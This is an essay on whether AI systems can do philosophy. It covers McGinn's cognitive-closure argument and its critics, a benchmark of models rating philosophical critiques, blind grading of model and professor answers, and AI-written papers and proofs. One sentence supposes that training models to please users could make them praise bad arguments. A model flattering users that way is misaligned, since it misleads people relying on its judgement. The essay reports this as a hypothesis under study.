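Wei Dai (2025), in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, later considered a more ordinary explanation of his own success. He recalls struggling as an intern to learn a method for factoring large numbers, while another intern mastered it and presented an improvement in the same three months. Yet in 1998 he published one of the first descriptions of a cryptocurrency, and he thinks he has often recognised important problems long before other people. He used to attribute this to unusually good intuitions, but now suspects it was mostly good reasoning, together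 with a habit of looking for flaws in his own ideas and freedom from the pressures of an employer. He thinks he learned the habit in cryptography, where overconfident people are soon embarrassed.

If he is right, a habit he learned in a field with good feedback helped him in one without it, which is the kind of transfer that philosophical competence by default requires. But other cryptographers had the same feedback, so the feedback can't explain why he became interested in philosophy and they didn't. His independence, or something else about him, might explain it. He doubts that a few years of cryptography would reliably have the same effect on other people.

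### What a correlation can show

People who are good at philosophy seem to be better than average at reasoning in general. We would expect this if philosophy used only the same capacities as other fields, but also if it required a further ability that is more common among able people. Suppose one person in a thousand had a special philosophical insight, but one in twenty of those with the highest test scores did. Good philosophers would usually have high scores, but most people with high scores, including most cryptographers, would be poor philosophers. Differences in interest and practice could produce the same pattern without any special insight. A correlation between AI systems' general scores and their skill at judging arguments is open to similar doubts.

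The tests also don't measure the quality of philosophical work. The LSAT mostly tests whether people can tell what follows from a set of claims, not whether they can judge which claims to accept. Byrd similarly argues that someone who resists a tempting wrong answer to a sum on a reflection test may still have unexamined beliefs about God or morality. In Byrd's later study, people who got more puzzles right were more likely to be atheists (a correlation of 0.35, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), but their scores were unrelated to whether they thought ethics was based on duties or outcomes.

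A better study would give the same philosophical training to people with equal test scores and equal interest in the subject, then ask judges to mark their work without knowing who wrote it. If some people did much better than others on one topic after another, something that matters in philosophy would not be measured by general tests. It might be the kind of insight exceptionalists describe, or only patience. The study would also depend on the judges' ability to recognise good philosophy, and they could disagree widely about what that is.

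## Consciousness and the brain: questions beyond a mind's reach

Tests of reasoning compare people with one another, so they can't reveal a limit that everyone shares. Colin McGinn thinks there is such a limit, and that it prevents us from understanding how the brain produces consciousness. When someone stubs a toe, scientists can trace the signals from the foot to the brain, but they have much more trouble explaining why brain activity feels like something when kidney activity doesn't. McGinn believes this question, part of the mind-body problem, has an ordinary scientific answer that humans will never find.

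### The missing property

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist and aren't supernatural.

A closed mind may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought people do. It could observe that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and it could wonder why. But the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive and so can't think about. McGinn thinks we are in a similar position with consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

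1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. We can't find P by introspection, that is, by attending to our own experiences.
3. We can't find P by perceiving the brain.
4. We can't find P by inference from what we perceive in the brain.
5. We have no other way to form a concept of P.

Therefore, human minds are closed to P.

McGinn defends line 1 by comparing consciousness with life. Living things developed from lifeless matter, so something about the organisation of that matter must explain how. He thinks anyone who rejects miracles should say the same about consciousness.

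A person in pain knows what the pain is like, but she can't tell by introspection how it depends on her brain. A surgeon looking into her brain sees its shape, colour and texture, but not her pain. McGinn adds that nothing anyone could see there would explain the pain. The senses show us things in space, and it is hard to see how size, shape and position could explain a feeling.

McGinn needs line 4 because scientists often discover things they can't perceive. He thinks they form new concepts by extending what they do perceive, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. If they extend what they see in the brain, they get only more objects in space. They also introduce new properties only to explain their observations. Nobody has to mention pain to explain why one nerve cell makes another fire, so nobody has to mention the property that explains pain.

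*On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* describes this as an argument by elimination. Such arguments fail if they overlook an option, and McGinn's seems to. Researchers can record people's brain activity while they report what they feel, then look for a theory of why the two go together. The data would include the reported experiences, so the researchers might need P after all. McGinn also admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. He suggests that a very different mind, perhaps God's, might understand the brain and consciousness the way we understand numbers. But people can already think about numbers, and it isn't clear why only another kind of mind could apply that ability to this problem.

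McGinn separately argues that we can't understand how a bat's brain produces its experience of the echoes it navigates by, because we would need to know what that experience is like, and we can't. So even if we solved the problem for human brains, we could not solve it for every conscious creature. Patricia Churchland objected that nobody should expect an explanation of an experience to produce the experience. According to *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*, objections like this miss the point, because McGinn requires only that people grasp the concepts in a theory they claim to understand. This defence is fair, but partial understanding, such as knowing which parts of a bat's brain respond to echoes, would still be worth having.

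### Problems and mysteries

The general idea comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. Children learn the grammar of their language quickly and with little effort, although it is no simpler than advanced physics. Chomsky's explanation is that they are born prepared for languages of a certain kind, which also makes them bad at learning languages with a different structure. He thinks people may likewise be good at inventing some kinds of scientific theory and bad at others, and that the correct theory of why people freely say what they do may be out of reach. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also argued that the human mind has built-in limits, which he called "epistemic boundedness".

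McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, compares thinking with movement. People walk easily, swim with practice and can't fly. He lists signs that a question may be beyond us: generations of failure that distance or complexity can't explain, a sense of lacking the right concepts, and the same unsatisfactory theories recurring. Philosophy shows all these signs. But a subject without good ways to eliminate false theories would show most of them too, even if people could understand the true ones.

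In 1989 McGinn did not apply his account to free will, because he thought the concept was incoherent. McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, extends the account to free will, meaning, the self and other philosophical problems, though he asks readers only to take the hypothesis seriously. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, summarise the reason he gives. We understand things by finding their parts and the laws by which the parts combine. Water is liquid, for instance, because of how its molecules behave together. Philosophical problems resist this treatment:

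- **Consciousness:** a feeling doesn't seem to consist of brain cells in the way that water consists of molecules.
- **The self:** a person seems to be more than her body, and no sense shows us what else she is.
- **Meaning:** someone can think about Paris, but no arrangement of parts in her head seems to add up to being *about* Paris.
- **Free will:** if laws settle what the parts of her brain do, her choice doesn't seem free, and if chance settles it, the choice doesn't seem to be hers.

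McGinn illustrates the hypothesis with imaginary people who can think of gaps between objects but not inside them. They wonder how anyone can squeeze an object or cut it in two. The answer is that objects consist of atoms with space between them, which is fairly simple science. But these people can't think of it, so the question seems profound to them. McGinn suspects that our own philosophical questions seem profound for the same reason.

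The claim about parts and laws is hard to test. People understand natural selection, which isn't obviously a matter of parts combining. McGinn could stretch "parts" and "laws" to cover it, but then a theory of consciousness might fit too. The hypothesis also leaves out much of philosophy. McGinn puts ethics and politics in a separate class of "issues", which are disputes that no scientific theory could settle, so he doesn't claim that our minds can't reach the answer to Socrates' question about the weapons.

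### Asking without being able to answer

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have both objected to McGinn's comparison with animals, as Demircioğlu (2016) reports in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*. They argue that animals fail to understand the questions as well as the answers, as with rats and trigonometry, while we understand the question about consciousness.

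Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, describes Kriegel's more general argument from 2003. To understand a question, a person has to know what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not, even if she doesn't know how heavy he is. Kriegel thinks the same is true of problems and their solutions, so if we couldn't conceive of any possible solution to the mind-body problem, we couldn't tell it apart from other problems.

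Demircioğlu replies that a person can understand a question without understanding all its possible answers. A child can ask where something is even if a full answer would involve the theory of relativity, and someone who can count only to ten can still ask what John weighs. McGinn also has a rough idea of what a solution would do. It would make the link between brain and consciousness as unsurprising as the link between the liver and bile. This seems enough to answer Kriegel, since the people who can't think of gaps inside objects still know that they want to understand how cutting works.

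McGinn later became less confident that we understand the question. In *Interrogative Closure*, he points out that when we say the mind "depends on" the brain or the brain "causes" it, we are using words borrowed from other subjects, such as buildings and the weather. We observe only that changes in the brain go with changes in the mind. He compares us to a child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. He thinks we are completely closed to the solution but only partly closed to the question. He doesn't mention Dennett or Kriegel, but his suggestion would answer them, since a mind without the right concepts would probably ask the question badly.

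But this answer weakens his own position. As Kriegel argues, if we don't understand the problem, we can hardly say that nobody can solve it. The question might rest on a mistake. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that it could be like asking how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body. Or someone might find a better question, as Einstein did with simultaneity. Bevandić thinks that our present concepts may be too limited, but that progress on some other problem could give us new ones.

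Another objection is that McGinn's reasons for believing in closure contradict his claim that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, attributes this objection to Demircioğlu and rejects it. There need not be a contradiction, since you can know that a safe has a combination without being able to find it.

### A true theory that makes no sense to us

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if it can never make intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics, for example, allows a particle to be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists have equations that describe how such particles behave. Similarly, mathematicians calculate with infinity without being able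 to imagine infinite space. So even if no theory of consciousness ever makes intuitive sense to us, we might still find the true one.

This is a good objection to McGinn's claim about perception. He invites readers to imagine something visible in the brain that would make its link with consciousness less mysterious, and treats their failure as evidence that there is nothing to find. The objection is weaker against his claim about inference, because there he argues that we could never form the concept a true theory needs, not just that the theory would seem strange.

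Vlerick and Boudry also point out that people can extend their abilities. Equations let physicists go beyond what they can picture, and Dennett recommends thought experiments, which he calls "intuition pumps", to stretch what people find intuitive. The claims that the earth moves and that tiny organisms can kill people once seemed incredible. Scientists divide work, so a group may develop a theory that no member could have developed alone. McGinn accepts that people can sometimes use one mental ability to get around the bias of another, as when an adult laboriously works out a language that no child would pick up naturally. To show that we are closed to a question, he would have to rule out every such combination of abilities, tools and people.

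Dennett complained in 1991 that McGinn had set limits to human knowledge without looking at the concepts that scientists had already developed. McGinn had said in 1989 that the more scientists learned about the brain, the more remote from consciousness their findings seemed. The findings may seem that way, but this doesn't show that people can't form the concepts needed to explain consciousness. McGinn has given reasons to take seriously the idea that some questions are beyond human minds, but he hasn't shown that the link between brain and consciousness is one of them.

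### Failing with ordinary capacities

If McGinn is right about consciousness, philosophers study it with the same perception, introspection and inference that everyone else uses, and they fail because these abilities suit other tasks. Anti-exceptionalism about capacities could therefore be true even if humans can't solve some philosophical problems. McGinn has argued elsewhere that philosophy did not grow out of any older ability, but the case for cognitive closure doesn't depend on that claim.

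Williamson doubts that evolution would have devoted resources to a separate philosophical faculty. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn similarly explains cognitive closure by the resources that mental abilities require. He accepts that useful abilities also bring some other knowledge, but he doubts that this knowledge extends to everything.

Closure is also more serious than the misleading heuristics Williamson describes. McGinn uses "bias" for a tendency that makes a question hard for us but may leave it solvable. Williamson could notice a heuristic's mistakes by comparing verdicts, but comparison would not help someone who lacked the concept needed for the right verdict.

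### Minds with different limits

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it and others couldn't, and absolutely closed if no mind could. He isn't sure which the mind-body problem is, but he thinks more intelligence of the human kind would not help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. An AI system might likewise become more capable in general without gaining the concept it needed to solve the problem.

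A language model doesn't form concepts as people do, but it learns from what people have written. Whether it would share our limits may depend on whether we lack the concepts we need or have them but can't combine them into theories, a distinction McGinn draws. Suppose developers trained a model on everything written by the people who can't think of gaps inside objects. These texts would mention the insides of stones and the gaps between houses. A model without the writers' limitation could combine the two ideas and suggest that stones have gaps inside them. If the writers had no idea of gaps at all, the model would have much less to work with, unless it could also learn from scientific instruments.

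Training could also remove this advantage. If the same people rated the model's answers, they would mark "stones have gaps inside them" as nonsense, and the model would learn not to say it.

Machines may also have their own limits, perhaps including a lack of consciousness. McGinn argues that any substantial theory of what concepts are implies that a thinker could have some concepts without having all of them. Developers can pay for abilities that evolution never favoured, but their budgets are also limited, and they may neglect abilities that have no obvious use or that nobody knows how to test. Such a limit would be hard to recognise from outside. A model that kept repeating the familiar theories of consciousness might be unable to grasp the answer, or it might just be imitating the philosophers it learned from.

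### Answers that no human can check

Suppose a machine did find P. McGinn thinks anyone who grasped P would stop being puzzled, but humans can't grasp it, so the machine could not explain it to us. On Vlerick and Boudry's view, the machine might give us a theory we could write down and use, even if it never made sense to us.

People could partly test a theory like that. If it predicted which brain activity goes with which experience, researchers could compare the predictions with what volunteers say they feel. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the theory described the pattern correctly, but weaker evidence that it explained the pattern, since other theories could make the same predictions. Bats can't describe their experiences, so the test would be harder to run on them. A theory of free will might predict nothing observable.

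Without predictions, people would have to check the machine's reasoning. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If someone tells you the combination of a safe, you can try it in a few seconds. But confirming that a chess move is the best one available can be as hard as finding it yourself, because you may have to consider the replies to it, the replies to those, and so on. Philosophical arguments may often be hard to check for a similar reason. A good argument has to survive the best objections, and someone who can't think of those objections can't tell whether it does. People can't even start checking an argument if one of its premises contains a concept they can't form.

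They could ask other AI systems to check it instead. Agreement among systems that had learned in very different ways would be some evidence that the answer was right, but systems that had learned from the same texts could easily share a mistake. People already accept results they can't follow, but usually because other people can follow them.

If a machine concluded, for reasons no human could understand, that certain computers could suffer, people would have to decide how to treat those computers without knowing whether the machine was right.

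## Language models judging arguments

People can often tell whether an objection to an argument is any good without knowing whether the argument's conclusion is true. Researchers have therefore compared language models' judgements of objections with experts' to test whether the models are getting better at philosophy. Others have had philosophers grade models' answers.

### Scoring objections instead of conclusions

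In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if people can't realistically find out the true answer and have no widely accepted method for settling it, but can make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many topics involve both kinds of question. For example, mathematicians can prove that no voting system meets a certain list of requirements, but whether those requirements capture what we mean by "fair" is a conceptual question.

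The approach assumes that people agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions, especially when they know what the other side has already said. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the view fails if the amount of well-being is infinite. If Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can agree about that whether or not they are utilitarians.

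In 2024, Oesterheld and other colleagues published a set of questions for models about decision problems in which someone has predicted what you will choose. Cooper and colleagues group it with tests of whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, or of which theory it prefers. Questions about what a theory recommends have definite answers, but questions about preferences only reveal the model's opinion. Rating objections is closer to what philosophers do when they discuss each other's work.

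The newer dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, the mind, politics and AI safety. Many positions come from books, blogs and student essays. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings in total, and Cooper alone gave 946. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
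|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

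Centrality multiplied by strength gives the extent to which a critique refutes the position. The raters start from this product and adjust it for things like insight and errors to reach an overall score. For example, one position recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique imagines a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically. Four raters agreed that this was correct, but the position also mentions other advantages of approval voting, and their overall scores were only 0.27 to 0.35. A critique that only appeals to authority, such as by saying that most philosophers reject a view, gets 0 for strength.

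### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

David Hume is famous for asking how anyone can get from statements about what is the case to a conclusion about what ought to be. One position in the dataset claims to do it:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry her.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual, since one reports a belief and the other describes how accurate someone's beliefs are.

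One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word appears only in the description of a belief. Reporting that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry doesn't imply that he ought to, just as reporting that people believed in witches doesn't imply that there were any. A better critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

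Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, which is why the critique fails. But it then said that the premise "smuggles in" moral content through what the belief is about, and praised the critique for noticing this. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes and consider it typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the instructions included worked examples, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

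Getting this case right doesn't seem to take special insight. When people pass on gossip, they distinguish between saying something and reporting that someone else thinks it. Opus 4's mistake resembles the one people make on the bat-and-ball problem, where they accept a plausible first answer without checking it.

### A measure of error

Cooper and colleagues' main measure is whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Suppose Cooper gives three critiques 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43. They form three pairs, with gaps of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.02. If the model orders a pair as Cooper does, its error on that pair is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the whole gap, and if it rates them equally, the error is half the gap. The error for the position is the average over its pairs:

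- A model that reverses only the two weaker critiques gets 0.02 / 3, or about 0.007.
- A model that ranks the best critique between the other two gets 0.45 / 3 = 0.15.
- A model that rates all three equally gets (0.225 + 0.235 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.157.

Near-ties therefore carry little weight, which makes sense because the expert could easily be wrong about them. The measure doesn't depend on how high the scores are. A model that gave the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no error on that pair.

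The researchers averaged the errors over 255 positions, using Cooper's ratings as the standard. These are some of the results:

| Model | Date of version | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
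| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
| Random scores | n/a | 0.173 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, but GPT-5 is clearly better than GPT-4o. Random scoring would get half of the total weight wrong on average, while GPT-5 got a little under a quarter of it wrong.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The ranking also resembles rankings based on general benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues had thought it might not, because training models to please users could make them too ready to praise a bad argument, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

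This is fairly direct evidence for philosophical competence by default. As models became more capable in general, they also became better at judging philosophical arguments, which we would expect if both depend on the same capacities. But models change in many ways from one version to the next, and a newer one may have learned from more philosophy, so the two could have improved together for separate reasons. Spotting a bad objection is also often a matter of logic and careful reading, so an exceptionalist about insight could accept the result and say that insight matters when people choose their premises.

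### Thinking for longer

It would be more informative to compare models that differ in only one way, and the dataset comes close to allowing this. Developers train some models to reason at length before they answer, which they call "thinking", and this has greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that were the same or nearly the same except that only one model in each pair used thinking. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were small. For instance, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

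The researchers' best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. But models without thinking also worked through the rubric in writing before scoring, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more reasoning. It also excludes OpenAI's models, including GPT-5 and o3-pro, which had the lowest errors and both reason at length.

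Still, the result is a reason to use the phrase "general capability" carefully. Whatever made newer and larger models better at many things also made them better at judging arguments, but a method that greatly improved their mathematics made little difference. Whether models acquire philosophical skill by default may therefore depend on which kind of training produces future gains.

### Agreeing with experts

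Cooper and colleagues also combined scores on the seven dimensions into one measure of how far two judges differ. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208 on the same critiques. For two other experts, the differences were 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. The researchers concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. They tested no model released after August 2025, so models may have reached it since.

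A model could score well on the dataset by recognising the style of the critiques, without understanding the arguments. The models' critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. The human raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell. The dataset also probably makes the best models look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which those models disagreed and some that they had wrongly rated highly.

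To measure agreement, four of the raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank, and only three remained large. Raters often agreed about how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, though these raters were colleagues, and a more varied group might agree less.

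One of the three disagreements was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people does. The critique is that it is odd to say that someone born without legs is free to walk, but someone whose government had her legs removed at birth is not. Three raters gave the critique between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. A model that gave it 0.75 would agree with most of the experts but would count as less accurate than one that gave it 0.35, because Cooper's ratings are the standard.

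The raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique is that deafening a newborn makes her worse off, whereas the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this critique convincing at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to the principle behind it. A rater could score the critique on its immediate appeal or on how well it survives those objections.

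A model with a very low error therefore judges arguments much as Cooper does. For Aunt Dahlia's argument, this agreement is good evidence that the model is right, because anyone can follow why the bad critique fails. For the critique about legs, it is evidence only that the model and Cooper judge the same things to be odd, and the trolley studies suggest that philosophers' verdicts of this kind can depend on the order of the cases they read. If all the raters shared a mistake, a model that also made it would score better than one that didn't.

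Cooper partly guarded against this by rechecking the ratings on which she and the strongest models disagreed most. She reread most of her ratings of the 52 shared critiques with the models' judgements available, and thought that rereading had helped her more than the judgements had. But this check works only when the human rater can see that the model's judgement has merit.

Even a philosopher with perfect ratings of every objection to utilitarianism would have to weigh several good objections against several good arguments in its favour.

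### Blind grading

Opinions of how well models write philosophy, a different task from judging it, have changed quickly. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes early research in which GPT-3, a 2020 model, produced philosophy in the style of Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell it from the human original more often than by chance, but less often than expected. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who did not find models useful for critical thinking because the models lacked stable beliefs and initiative. By the end of that year, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe thought OpenAI's o1 could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) also quotes her as saying that many of her conversations with professional philosophers had been much more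 philosophical.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 philosophy students and scholars for three years. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate humans from machines. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one, and a model answered all of them. The participants then graded the answers out of 5 without knowing who had written them.

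| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six qualities that participants graded. Its largest advantage was in coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and its smallest was in originality (3.8 against 3.6).

The study is small, some participants dropped out, and the 2025 paper reports no statistical tests. The professors may not have tried very hard, since participants received only 40 yuan a year (about $6). Originality is hard to grade, because an idea from an obscure article looks original to anyone who hasn't read it, and some of the graders were undergraduates. The grading may not have been completely blind. In experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people could tell whether a human or a model had written a justification for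 a choice more often than by chance, though less than 75% of the time. But the participants in the philosophy study were critical of AI, so if they recognised its answers, they would probably have marked them down.

In interviews, the same participants became more convinced over the three years that AI can't really do philosophy. A later version of the study, discussed in Justin Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), describes this mismatch as a failure to update fixed beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, suggests the participants may have been moving the goalposts. The researchers' kinder explanation is that AI made the participants think harder about the parts of philosophy they consider essentially human, such as lived experience. Weinberg suspects both explanations are partly true.

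The participants may also have been answering two different questions. Someone can consistently say that an answer is original and that its author doesn't understand it, but the second judgment isn't about the answer's quality. One participant did criticize the quality of a model's answers. When he attacked its argument for free will, it repeated its earlier points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Grading single answers could not have revealed this weakness, which would matter a great deal in a conversation like the one between Socrates and Polemarchus.

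### Papers and prizes

In October 2026 Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher who co-founded the journal *Ergo*, claimed that with a little human guidance, anyone can use AI to produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*). In a longer quotation in Downes (2026), *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag*, he adds that the computer's work is in some ways better than his own could ever be.

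In the same month David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. He also accepts much of what sceptics say about the papers, including that without a lot of help, models tend to write badly and concentrate on minor technical points. He is still optimistic, because answering one philosophical question often requires work on several others, and AI systems can search many debates at once for relevant claims and counterexamples.

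Weisberg and Strohmaier could both be right, since most papers by humans don't solve a philosophical problem either. Philosophers rarely agree on the answer to a big question, so a solution would be hard to document whether a human or an AI found it. The lack of documented solutions by AI is therefore weak evidence that AI is worse than human philosophers. But it does show that AI has not yet produced a philosophical result that nearly everyone accepts, as Gettier did.

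Weisberg's figure is only an impression. News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) calls it hyperbolic and argues that it leaves out the history of philosophy. Scholars of Descartes, for example, need to know exactly what he wrote, but language models reproduce the gist of their training text better than its exact wording. This may be less of an obstacle for philosophers who work only on current problems.

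Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles, including a largely AI-written one that a journal published deliberately in August 2026, and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Amos Wollen, in an article that Weinberg (2026) links to in *Mini-Heap*, says other authors have used AI without disclosing it. Acceptance by a journal is some evidence of quality, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many such papers journals rejected and how much of each one a person wrote.

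Referees also see the failures. One referee, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), says that AI-written submissions often contain an interesting idea that he would like to see someone turn into a good paper. He adds that about half of the submissions seem to argue that AI systems can't know anything.

Another objection to AI-written papers is that they are harder to trust. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that a published paper is evidence that an expert thought its claims through, and that this evidence is weaker if a human only approved what a model wrote. This matters most to readers who can't assess a paper's argument themselves. But a commenter questions the assumption that human experts think better than models, and the objection would weaken if models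 became reliable judges of their own work.

The AI Philosophy Competition should provide a more careful assessment. Entrants could submit up to three essays by 31 October 2026, each with a report on how they produced it. The essays had to be mostly AI-generated. The judges include David Chalmers and Herman Cappelen, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Forethought, which published the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, is paying for the competition. The winning essays will show what AI can produce when people work hard to get good philosophy out of it, which may be much better than what it produces for anyone who simply asks. However, the judges will know that every essay is mostly AI-generated, and the competition includes no essays by human philosophers for comparison.

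## Machine-proved theorems: from mathematics to philosophy

A computer can check whether an AI-written proof is correct, and developers have used such checks to train systems that now solve famous problems in mathematics. Judges can disagree about whether an AI-written essay is good philosophy, but if philosophers and mathematicians reason in much the same way, training on proofs might also make AI systems good at philosophy.

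### Permanents and determinants

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that the papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and solved special cases of another 27%. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, gives the total as 337, roughly the number in those two groups combined. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous thirty years.

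In November Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, then

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

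permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In a larger grid, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same except that you subtract half of the products instead of adding them.

A 20 × 20 grid has more than two quintillion products, but the determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn nearly half of the grid into zeros first and finish in a few thousand steps. For example, the grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. Subtracting three times the top row from the bottom one gives the rows 1, 2 and 0, −2, and the determinant is still −2. But the permanent changes from 10 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for permanents.

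Valiant conjectured that no other shortcut does either. Suppose a method uses only addition and multiplication, and let *n* be the number of rows. He thought that the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ or even *n*¹⁰⁰. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant and log *n* is the power of 2 that equals *n*. To compare this with a polynomial *n*^*k*, write *n*^*k* as 2^(*k* log *n*). The exponent in Anthropic's bound is *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) times log *n*, and *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) eventually exceeds any fixed *k*. So no polynomial number of steps is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which leads to the same conclusion.

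### What Lean checks

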